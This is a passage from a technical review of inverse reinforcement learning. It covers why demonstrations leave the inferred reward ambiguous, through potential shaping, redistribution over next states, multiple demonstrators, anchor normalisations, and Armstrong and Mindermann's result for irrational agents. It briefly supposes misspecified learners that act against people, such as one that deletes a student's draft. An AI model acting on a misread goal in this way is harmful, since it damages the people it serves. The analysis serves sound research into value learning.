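Every total from A is the same as before. Every total from B is lower by 5, so the plans stay in the same order. A robot at B does best to take a single penalty of 4, because staying brings a penalty of 0.5 at every step, which adds up to 5.

The same cancellation happens in any environment. The robot gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so after n steps the total has changed by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the latest. As n grows, the first term approaches zero. The remaining change, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which no action can affect.

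People therefore cannot safely infer a goal from the individual numbers in a learned reward function. An engineer inspecting the shaped reward would probably conclude that the operator likes reaching B and dislikes arriving at G.

The length of the episode also matters. Suppose an engineer stops the robot after ten steps and adds up its shaped reward. If the robot is at B, its total still includes B's potential and comes to 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.74, compared with only 0.9 for a robot that went straight to G. For any cut-off of 16 steps or fewer, the shaped reward favours ending up at B over reaching the goal.

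Adding a constant reward requires similar care. Adding 1 to every step is potential shaping with Φ = −10 everywhere, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. This is harmless in the three-room house, where the episode never ends. But in the corridor, G must have potential 0, so a bonus of 1 per step until the robot enters G is not potential shaping. With this bonus, staying at A forever earns 10, while going straight to G earns 2.8. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring how people choose routes and activities, calls constant shifts harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

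### Redistribution over next states

The other kind of change concerns actions with uncertain results. Optimal behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action, so two reward functions lead to the same behaviour if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)],

where E is the average over the possible next states S′. Skalse and colleagues call a change of this kind *S′-redistribution*.

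Suppose the floor at B is slippery, so that going right takes the robot to G four times in five, and otherwise it slips and stays at B. Going right is then worth 0.8 on average both to an operator who values reaching G at 1 and slipping at 0, and to one who values reaching G at 0 and slipping at 4. The two would steer the robot the same way, even though they want different outcomes. If someone repairs the floor, going right is worth 1 to the first operator and 0 to the second.

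Impossible transitions are an extreme case. No action leads directly from A to G, so a consistent reward function can assign that transition any number.

Skalse and colleagues show that this becomes serious when a system uses a learned reward in a new environment. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose next-state probabilities differ between the old and new environments, some redistribution of the true reward produces all of those averages in the new environment while fitting the old data perfectly.

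This result relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Restricting the reward class to functions of the current state and action makes redistribution impossible, but it can also exclude the true goal. A learner with this restriction would assign 0.8 to going right at B both on the slippery floor and after the repair, when the correct value is 1.

### What optimal and error-prone demonstrators reveal

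How far demonstrations narrow down the reward depends on the planner. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which rewards remain possible under three common models of the planner.

Their optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions and, where several are equally good, takes each of them some of the time. A reward function R₂ fits this behaviour exactly when there is a list of numbers Ψ, one per state, such that

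E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under the true reward and for no others. The numbers Ψ are the values of the states under R₂. This gives a recipe for constructing every consistent reward: choose any values for the non-terminal states, set the reward of each best action so that it achieves them exactly, and give every other action anything less. In the corridor, one could choose a value of 7 for A and −3 for B. Going right must then earn 9.7 at A and −3 at B, while staying can earn any amount below 0.7 at A and below −0.3 at B. The demonstrations reveal which actions are best but not how much worse the others are.

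They do exclude the constant reward. An indifferent operator of this kind would sometimes stay put, so an operator who always goes right is not indifferent. Ng and Russell's condition admits the constant reward because, without an assumption about ties, an indifferent operator might go right every time.

Demonstrators who make mistakes reveal more, provided their mistakes follow a known pattern. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator chooses actions with probability

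π(a | s) ∝ exp(β A(s, a)).

Here A(s, a) is the *advantage* of taking action a in state s, which is the total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, minus the total reward from acting optimally throughout. It is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. The number β measures the person's reliability. The larger it is, the less often they make mistakes that lose a lot of reward.

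In the corridor, staying for one step loses 0.1 at B and 0.09 at A. If β is 10, the odds of going right at B are e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7 to 1, so the person goes right 73% of the time there and 71% at A. A learner that knows β can calculate the losses from these percentages. The shaped reward produces the same percentages, because staying once at B lowers the total from −4 to −4.1, which is also a loss of 0.1. A reward of 2 for entering G would double the losses and raise the percentage at B from 73% to 88%.

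Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if potential shaping and S′-redistribution turn one into the other. The scale of the reward is identifiable here only because the learner knows β, since doubling the reward and halving β would leave every action probability unchanged.

The third model is the *maximum-causal-entropy* demonstrator, who maximises the total reward plus a bonus, weighted by 1/β, for acting unpredictably. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total of the reward and later bonuses after taking action a in state s. Unlike the Boltzmann-rational person, this demonstrator takes into account that their own later actions will be random.

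The reward is again ambiguous up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that shaping leaves the policy unchanged. Shaping shifts Q by the same amount for every action in a state, so the shift cancels when one compares the actions' probabilities. Kang credits the identification result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for a model in which people respond to influences the researcher cannot see. Under standard assumptions about those influences, this model predicts the same behaviour as one in which people have a taste for variety, so choices alone cannot show which of the two explains a person's inconsistency.

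For this demonstrator, one can write down every consistent reward that depends on the state and action. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula

R_f(s, a) = f(s) + λ log π(a | s) − γE[f(S′)],

where λ is the weight of the bonus and f is any function of the state. If f is zero everywhere, only λ log π(a | s) remains, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes as a particularly simple representative of the set. It scores each action by how often the demonstrator takes it. If a person goes right at B four times in five and λ is 1, going right earns log 0.8, about −0.22, and staying earns log 0.2, about −1.61.

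One can construct a reward that fits a demonstrated policy from the policy itself, without knowing anything about the person's goals, as long as the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. In effect, this reward describes the goal as "act as this person acts". For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, it has the same role as the constant reward in Ng and Russell's test, because it always fits but doesn't explain the behaviour. Any information a learned reward gives about the goal beyond a record of behaviour has to come from the designer's restrictions on the reward class.

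The results for error-prone demonstrators also require that the errors stay in the data, which is a problem for positive-only learning. Suppose a trainer keeps only the recordings in which the person walks straight to G, because those are the successful ones. The learner then sees the person go right 100% of the time and no longer has the percentages that revealed the losses of 0.1 and 0.09. If it still assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10, the filtered data will drive its estimate of the loss from staying upward without limit. At best, the learner can draw the weaker conclusions available from an optimal demonstrator.

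Even unfiltered recordings may not fit any of the three models. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and the ambiguity grows when the learner does not know how rational the person is.

### States the demonstrator never visits

A learner working from recordings sees the policy only in the states the demonstrator visits. This makes little difference for the two error-prone models, because their demonstrators take each action some of the time and so, given unlimited recordings, visit every state reachable from the start. The only additional ambiguity is in the rewards of unreachable transitions.

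An optimal demonstrator may leave much of the environment unvisited, however long the recordings continue. Rewards there can vary enormously, as long as going there does not become attractive. Suppose a door leads from A to a side room, C, which the demonstrator never enters. A consistent reward function could give 100 for every step spent in C, giving C a value of 1,000, as long as the penalty for going through the door is more than 899.1. A robot with this reward function behaves correctly if it starts at A or B, but stays in C forever if someone puts it there.

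### Comparisons between courses of action

Many developers ask people to compare two courses of action and choose the better one. Each answer marks one option as worse, so these comparisons are not positive-only data, but they show how much of the ambiguity comes from relying on demonstrations. In a standard model, the person sometimes errs but favours the option with the higher total reward, and the odds of choosing it grow exponentially with the difference between the totals.

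If the options being compared include short fragments of behaviour, Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons identify the reward of every possible transition exactly. In the corridor, someone could ask the operator to choose between moving from A to B and staying at A for one step. Under the true reward both are worth 0, so the answers would split evenly. Under the shaped reward moving to B is worth 4.5 more, so the answers would heavily favour it. Comparisons of complete courses of action starting from A cannot distinguish the two reward functions, because each course has the same total reward under both.

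When an operator sometimes errs in comparing fragments, the frequency of errors shows how much the fragments differ in reward, whereas perfect answers show only their order. Knowing the order of all fragments is not always enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

### Continuous states and diffusion policies

Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for maximum-entropy demonstrators to very general spaces, including continuous ones, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The demonstrator's behaviour in a given environment determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on events that have probability zero under the demonstrator's policy. In a continuous space,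 these events can include arriving at one exact position, as well as reaching places the demonstrator never goes.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also study rewards that are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. Some changes to the weights have no effect on behaviour, and these changes are the same whatever the true weights are. The corridor illustrates this, although it has discounting and no fixed length. Suppose the features count moves from A to B, moves from B to G, and steps spent staying at B. The true weights are (0, 1, 0) and the shaped weights are (4.5, −4, −0.5). Adding any multiple of their difference, (4.5, −5, −0.5), to the true weights leaves the behaviour unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with n recordings, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but their measure of error ignores changes that have no effect on behaviour, and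 more recordings do not help to rule those changes out.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, find the same limit in *diffusion policies*, a popular type of robot controller. A diffusion policy starts from a random action and refines it in small steps until it resembles what a demonstrator would do. At each step, a neural network computes the direction in which the action becomes more typical of the demonstrator. Ji and colleagues prove that, for a maximum-entropy demonstrator, this is also the direction in which Q rises fastest. Adding up these directions along a path from one action to another therefore gives the difference in Q between the two actions. The total must be the same for every path, or the system could rank one action above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Their system, EnergyFlow, ensures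 this by learning a single score for each state and action and computing the directions from that score.

If the learned directions are accurate, the scores rank the actions within each state exactly. Scores from different states are not comparable, because each state adds its own unknown constant. In the corridor, the scores would show that at both A and B going right is better than staying, but not whether it is better to be at A or at B. The best total from A is 0.9 under both the true and the shaped reward, but the best total from B is 1 under the true reward and −4 under the shaped one.

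The unknown constants can lead to the wrong behaviour when an engineer uses the scores as rewards and trains another system to maximise their sum. Suppose the constants are zero and the scores equal the ordinary action values in the corridor. Going right then scores higher than staying in both states, with 0.9 against 0.81 at A and 1 against 0.9 at B. But a robot that maximises the discounted sum will go to B and stay there, because 0.9 at every step adds up to 9 after discounting, while entering G brings 1 and ends the episode.

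Ji and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a baseline in each state, which leaves only the relative merits of the actions. In their experiments on robot manipulation, this signal was more useful for further reinforcement learning than rewards from adversarial methods, which train a reward model to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the system's own. If the baseline in the corridor is the score of the best action, going right earns 0 in both states, while staying earns −0.09 at A and −0.1 at B. The robot then goes straight to G. These numbers are the true reward after shaping with potentials of 0.9 at A and 1 at B, and they include no reward for reaching the goal.

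## What further environments and assumptions settle

The potentials in the shaped corridor reward cancel because the operator discounts each step by 0.9, so they would not cancel for a second operator with the same goal but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the true reward, going right at B is still worth 1 and staying at B forever is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, entering G gives a reward of −4, while staying at B gives 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 1, so someone with that reward would stay at B. If the second operator acts optimally and walks on to G, the shaped reward is wrong.

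A milder version of it is still possible. If B has a potential of b instead of 5, and A and G stay at 0, then entering G earns 1 − b, and staying at B forever earns the impatient operator −0.2b in total. Going right at B rules out any b above 1.25, and going right at A rules out any b below −1.25. Any value in between fits both operators.

If the operators make mistakes in a known pattern, no such range remains. The patient operator's percentages fix the reward up to potential shaping, so a potential of b at B lowers the reward for entering G by b and the reward for staying by 0.1b. For the impatient operator, a potential of c lowers the same two rewards by c and 0.5c. A reward that fits both people needs b = c and 0.1b = 0.5c, so b and c must both be zero. The same argument works at A, so only the true reward remains for the moves the corridor allows.

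### When two demonstrators are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this for maximum-entropy demonstrators. The two demonstrators must share a reward that depends on the state and the action, but they may differ in their discount factors, their environments or both. The learner knows these, along with both policies and the weight of the entropy bonus. The theorem also requires the pair to be *value-distinguishing*. This means that if two functions of the state, w and w̃, satisfy

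w(s) − γE[w(S′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(S′)]

for every state and action, then at least one of them is constant. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second demonstrator. Each side is a change that potential shaping can make to the reward without affecting that demonstrator's behaviour, so a solution in which neither function is constant would be a change that neither person's behaviour reveals. If there is none, the two policies fix the reward up to an added constant.

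Two people's policies can be enough to determine the reward. With ten states and three actions, the reward consists of 30 numbers. One policy supplies 20 independent percentages, since the three in each state must add up to 100%, and so leaves ten numbers free. A second policy supplies 20 more, though only ten numbers were still free. There may therefore be no reward that fits both people, which would show that they do not share a goal or that the learner has the wrong model of one of them.

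The original condition is awkward to check. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a calculation of a matrix's rank. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the two environments' transition probabilities, and then stack these pairs for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the resulting matrix is one less than its number of columns. In their tests, all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions met this condition, as did two versions of a 100-square grid in which random drift replaced the chosen move 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

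Passing the test does not guarantee a good estimate from limited data. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations may be so nearly redundant that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. Suppose the two operators in the corridor had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89. A potential of b at B would lower the reward for staying by 0.1b for one and 0.11b for the other. That gap is 40 times smaller than it would be with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The learner also has to know the discount factors, and Skalse and Abate's results on slightly wrong discount factors suggest that this requirement is demanding. It may be possible to relax it, since *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that experts with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards.

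One person can sometimes supply the variation, because someone with a deadline looks less far ahead as it approaches. With one move left at B, entering G is better than staying under the true reward (1 versus 0), but staying is better under the shaped reward (−0.5 versus −4). Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which behaviour before a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant. For example, a deadline of d + 1 moves is enough if each action has only one possible result and the person can stay put at the start and reach every state within d moves. The learner must also know the reward for the final state, and the ambiguity returns if the other rewards can depend on how much time is left.

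### Variables that nobody's actions affect

Some ambiguity remains however many demonstrators there are. Suppose the state of the three-room house includes the weather, and one operator enjoys sunshine while another doesn't care. The first gets an extra reward of 1 on every sunny day, whatever the robot does. This bonus adds the same amount to the total of every policy, so the two operators steer the robot identically in both wet and dry climates. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant, whenever the state includes an *exogenous* variable like this, which changes independently of the actions and of the rest of the state.

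This does no harm as long as nobody can control the weather. But a system that could change the weather would need to know whether its operator likes sunshine, and recordings made by people who couldn't change the weather contain no information about that.

When the variable remains exogenous, a learner may still find a reward that works in other environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward consistent with two experts is guaranteed to produce optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not rule out any more rewards. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around. Experts from four wind patterns were not enough to identify the reward, and adding more experts did not narrow it down further. Even so, the recovered reward produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

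Their other example is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. Two firms facing different amounts of fluctuation were not enough to identify the reward, because the matrix had rank 552 and the test requires 799. The recovered reward still predicted behaviour when the fluctuations were much larger than either firm had faced. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the learner could identify the weights exactly. This restriction rules out any preference about productivity for its own sake. That is correct in this model, because the researchers wrote the reward themselves, but it would be an assumption about a real firm.

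### Choosing where to watch

The examples so far take the environments as given, but an experimenter who can alter them can reduce the remaining ambiguity. In the three-room house, with the hall worth 0 and the study 1, the recordings left the kitchen's value anywhere between −9 and 1. Locking the study door shows whether the kitchen's value is positive. To measure it, the experimenter can put a passage of empty rooms, each worth 0, between the kitchen and the study. An optimal operator walks through n empty rooms only if 0.9ⁿ is at least the kitchen's value. If the operator walks through six but stays in the kitchen when there are seven, the value lies between 0.478 and 0.531.

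Amin and Singh show how precisely an experimenter can identify a reward function by rearranging all the transitions at will. They assume an optimal operator and a reward that depends only on the state. The experimenter first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. The states are paired up so that the operator, in either member of a pair, can stay there or move to the other, and the choice shows which is better. A similar tournament finds the worst state. The worst state is then assigned a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. In every other state, the operator chooses between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. An operator who values a state at 0.5 takes the gamble only if the best state has at least an even chance. By adjusting the odds in each new environment, the experimenter halves the range of possible values for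 every state at once. For 1,000 states, about 30 environments are enough to find each value to within a thousandth.

Amin and Singh consider such an all-powerful experimenter unrealistic, so they also study one who can only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Their algorithm looked for the maze that would eliminate the most candidate rewards even if the operator gave the least informative response. After 25 mazes, its average error on the worst-estimated square was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. No single maze they tried brought the error below 5. These results support choosing environments carefully, but they don't establish how many mazes a person would have to walk through, because the operators were simulated and never made mistakes.

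More recently, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied how someone who already knows the goal can best teach it, assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that a second would remove, because the first may offer no choice that trades off certain features against each other. In one pair of small grids, every reward consistent with the first layout was also consistent with the second, but not the reverse, so a teacher who used only the first would convey a reward that worked in both.

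Larian and colleagues' algorithm, HSCOT, lists every constraint on the weights that feedback in the available environments could supply. It then repeatedly selects the environment that adds the most new constraints, and chooses feedback within the selected environments in the same way. They tested it on simple grids and on grids with lava to avoid, holding back ten of the 50 layouts in each domain. Using demonstrations alone, it selected an average of 4.3 simple grids and 5.5 lava grids for teaching. The resulting rewards led to zero regret on the unseen simple grids and almost none on the unseen lava grids. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random over the layouts left more regret in both domains.

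Positive-only data can therefore contain enough information for transfer when someone picks the environments carefully. But the test was favourable, because the teacher knew the true weights and made no errors, the learner had the right features, and the unseen layouts came from the same generator as the others. A trainer who does not yet know what an operator wants cannot select examples this way.

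### The same average from different outcomes

A learned reward can lead to the wrong choice when the odds of an action's outcomes change, even if every state and action is familiar. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability during training. One operator values X at 10 and Y at 0, and another values X at 0 and Y at 10. The action is worth 5 on average to both, so they both choose a safe alternative worth 6. In deployment, X has probability 0.9. The action is now worth 9 to the first operator and 1 to the second, so only the first should take it.

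The true averages could be even further apart, because the rewards need not lie between 0 and 10. If X is worth 123.75 and Y is worth −113.75, the average is 5 in training and 100 in deployment. If X is worth −126.25 and Y is worth 136.25, the average is 5 in training and −100 in deployment. In these terms, Skalse and colleagues' transfer theorem is that the averages in training do not limit those in deployment wherever the probabilities have changed.

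The theorem holds for any change, however small, but a smaller change requires more extreme rewards to produce the same average. If X has probability 0.51 in deployment, an average of 100 requires a reward of 4,755 for X. A trainer who can justify assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 10 knows that the new average is between 4.9 and 5.1. If X has probability 0.9 instead, the same assumption only narrows the average to between 1 and 9.

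This example also shows a limit of the two-demonstrator theorem. Cao and colleagues assume that both demonstrators get the same reward for each action in each state. That assumption fails when the odds change, because an operator who cares about X gets 5 from the action in one environment and 9 in the other. Varying only the discount factor keeps the assumption true, but then the learner can never tell X from Y from the data. A learner can avoid this problem by attaching rewards to outcomes, as Amin and Singh do by giving each state its own reward, and by watching behaviour under different odds. This works only if the learner's description of the state includes whatever the operator cares about.

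### Normalisations

Economists often have no second environment. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for a long time and with little variation, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so past purchases alone are little help in predicting the effect of a large tax cut. Researchers estimate buyers' preferences and predict from those. To identify a single reward function from one environment, they need a *normalisation*, a convention that picks one of the reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour.

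The standard choice is an *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward the researcher treats as known. In a classic model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the researcher supplies the cost of a new one. Kang explains why this is enough for a maximum-entropy demonstrator. From the action frequencies, the researcher can infer how much better or worse each action is than the anchor in the same state. The anchor's value is its known reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, which links the values of different states. After solving for these values, the researcher can find every other reward by subtraction.

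In the corridor, what the operator appears to want depends on the choice of convention. The table also includes a different restriction, that the reward depends on the state but not the action. All three rewards fit the recordings perfectly with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Assumption | Right at A | Stay at A | Right at B | Stay at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Going right earns 0 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.1 |
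| The action makes no difference | −1/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |

The first row describes an operator who wants to reach G, the second an operator who dislikes waiting, and the last an operator who dislikes every step until the episode ends. If a builder adds an exit at A that ends the episode and earns 0, the first operator ignores it because walking to G is worth 0.9 under the first reward. The second operator is indifferent because walking to G is worth 0, and the last leaves at once because it is worth about −0.21.

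Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it "far from innocuous". These descriptions are compatible. An anchor excludes no pattern of behaviour, since some reward with the chosen anchor fits any policy that takes every action some of the time. For the same reason, no recording from that environment can show that the anchor is wrong. If a researcher reports that the corridor operator values G at 1, that number partly reflects the choice of anchor. Invoices for new engines give independent evidence about one cost of replacing them, but there is no comparable evidence about the reward for standing still at B.

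Some predictions are the same under every consistent reward, and these do not depend on the normalisation. Comparing a few candidate rewards is not enough to identify them. For example, all three rewards in the table predict that an operator whose discount factor fell to 0.5 would still walk to G, but the shaped reward with a potential of 5 at B fits the same recordings and predicts that this operator would stop at B. The transfer condition of Rolland and colleagues tests whether a prediction holds under every consistent reward.

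## Inferring values when people do not act optimally

Suppose a woman eats cake whenever someone offers it to her. A trainer who labels these occasions "successes" is assuming that she wanted to eat the cake. But she may be trying to give it up and failing every time, and the recordings would look the same. Until now the learner has known the operator's planner and only had to work out which rewards fit the behaviour. If it has to infer the planner as well, the ambiguity becomes much worse.

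### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the learner knows the environment and the whole of π, so observing the person further would give it no new information.

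Several pairs are compatible with always eating the cake:

| What her planner does | Reward for eating | Reward for declining | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | 1 | 0 | More cake |
| Picks the worst action | −1 | 0 | No cake |
| Eats cake whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Cake makes no difference |
| Eats cake whatever she wants | −1 | 0 | No cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and return the observed policy.

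Watching the woman in more environments does not help, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce whatever she does in any number of them. Two operators with different discount factors could expose the shaped reward in the corridor only because the learner had a correct model of how each one planned.

A cautious system cannot rely on finding a policy that does tolerably well under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that for every policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Comparing a reward function with its negative shows why. Suppose the largest possible regret is 10, which is the gap between the best and worst policies under some reward function R. If the system's policy scores at least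 5 below the best policy, its regret under R is at least 5. Otherwise, it scores more than 5 above the worst policy. That worst policy is the best one under −R, so the system's regret under −R is more than 5.

This describes the worst case. It does not establish how likely −R is, and a trainer with good reason to dismiss −R can do better.

### Why simplicity does not help

Most of these explanations seem absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then construct three compatible pairs that are very simple but contain no insight into the person:

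- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the person does in each state and 0 for anything else
- an *anti-greedy* planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else

The greedy pair treats everything the woman does as wanted for its own sake, including her mistakes. For a single decision about cake, this looks like the ordinary explanation that she likes cake. It looks stranger if she first queues in the rain for ten minutes, because the pair gives her a reward of 1 for every minute in the queue.

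These three pairs are nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be. Each consists of π plus a few instructions, and no compatible pair can be much shorter than π itself, because applying its planner to its reward produces π and takes only a few more instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for π has 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions never take more than 100. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,100. If an accurate account of the woman's wants and weaknesses takes 1,010,000 bits, a learner that halves a candidate's initial weight for every extra bit will favour a degenerate pair over that account by a factor of at least 2 to the power 9,900.

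Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an accurate account would be longer, mainly because it must specify biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers, which were irrelevant, changed how much those people would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

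A separate result holds whether or not the conjecture is true. Whatever the length of the accurate pair, negating both its planner and its reward produces the same behaviour, because the new planner does with −R exactly what the old one did with R. The program's length changes only slightly. So even if the true account were the simplest, one that attributes exactly the opposite values to the woman would be about as simple.

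Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the degenerate pairs. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward of 0, which is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not others that divide the complexity differently, nor the negated pair, whose planner and reward are about as complex as the originals.

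### The choice of language

Program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the woman's true planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of symbols, so that the simplest explanation is the correct one. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results for "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations they use, such as swapping a sign or searching for the largest number, add little to a program's length. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

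This is a gap in the theorem, but it gives a trainer little help, because to design a language that favours the true pair, the trainer would already need to know a lot about which pair is true.

Small differences in length also have a large effect, even between explanations that are "about as simple" as each other. If the negated pair takes ten more bits, a learner that halves the weight for each extra bit favours the original by about 1,000 to 1. But these odds depend on the programming language. If finding the smallest number takes less code than finding the largest, the anti-rational explanation could be shorter, and the learner would then assign a high probability to the woman hating cake.

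### "Is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of a problem that the philosopher David Hume described in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that no set of facts about what is the case implies a conclusion about what ought to be, unless one adds a premise that connects them. In this setting, the woman's behaviour is what is, and her reward function specifies what ought to happen. The missing premise concerns her planner. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing policy π from someone with reward R is

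P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. Nobody can calculate it without first choosing P(p), the initial weight of each planner.

The theorem is only about behaviour, so it does not exclude the possibility that a sufficiently thorough investigation of other facts about a person could discover what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which such facts help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his cards are better. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, or estimates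 it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half.

This works only if the engineer knows what the program's variables stand for. If Alice were human, someone would have to decide which processes in her brain represent wanting and which represent expecting. Evidence about the brain can make some of these decisions much more plausible than others, but someone has to interpret it, just as they have to interpret behaviour.

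### Assumptions that rule out the absurd explanations

People routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few simple ones will let a learner infer the rest from data. At least three kinds of normative assumption are available.

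**Some goals are already known.** *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that the student underestimated the work. A learner that instead attributes the behaviour to a strong preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

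The first method uses tasks where the learner knows what the demonstrator wants. It trains a neural network to reproduce the demonstrator's plans in those tasks, then searches for the rewards that would make the same network produce the behaviour seen in other tasks. In the cake example, a trainer might observe that the woman takes £10 when offered a choice of £10 or £5. If she wants more money, this choice shows that she is not anti-rational about money. If she plans the same way about cake, she likes cake.

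Both "ifs" are normative assumptions. The trainer has to be right about the known goals, and the person has to plan the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call the second a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. It is least reliable in cases like this one, because many people who are sensible about money lack self-control around cake.

The second method assumes that people are close to rational and does not require their goals to be given in advance. It starts with a network that imitates a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrations. This favours explanations in which people mostly achieve what they want.

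Shah and colleagues tested both methods on six simulated demonstrators in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a reward or penalty. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and the other five had biases such as looking only a few steps ahead, being tempted by a nearby reward, or being overconfident that moves would turn out as intended. Each demonstrator came in two versions, with and without random errors. The scores below are the reward that a perfect planner earns by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum.

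| How the learner models the demonstrator | Average over all 12 | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on tasks with known goals | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network that starts near-rational, then adapts | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network that adapts without the near-rational start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Network that assumes random errors only | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
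| Network that assumes no errors | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Exact calculation in place of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Without the near-rational start, the inferred rewards were almost useless. Shah and colleagues had expected this, because an agent maximising a reward then cannot be distinguished from one minimising its negative.

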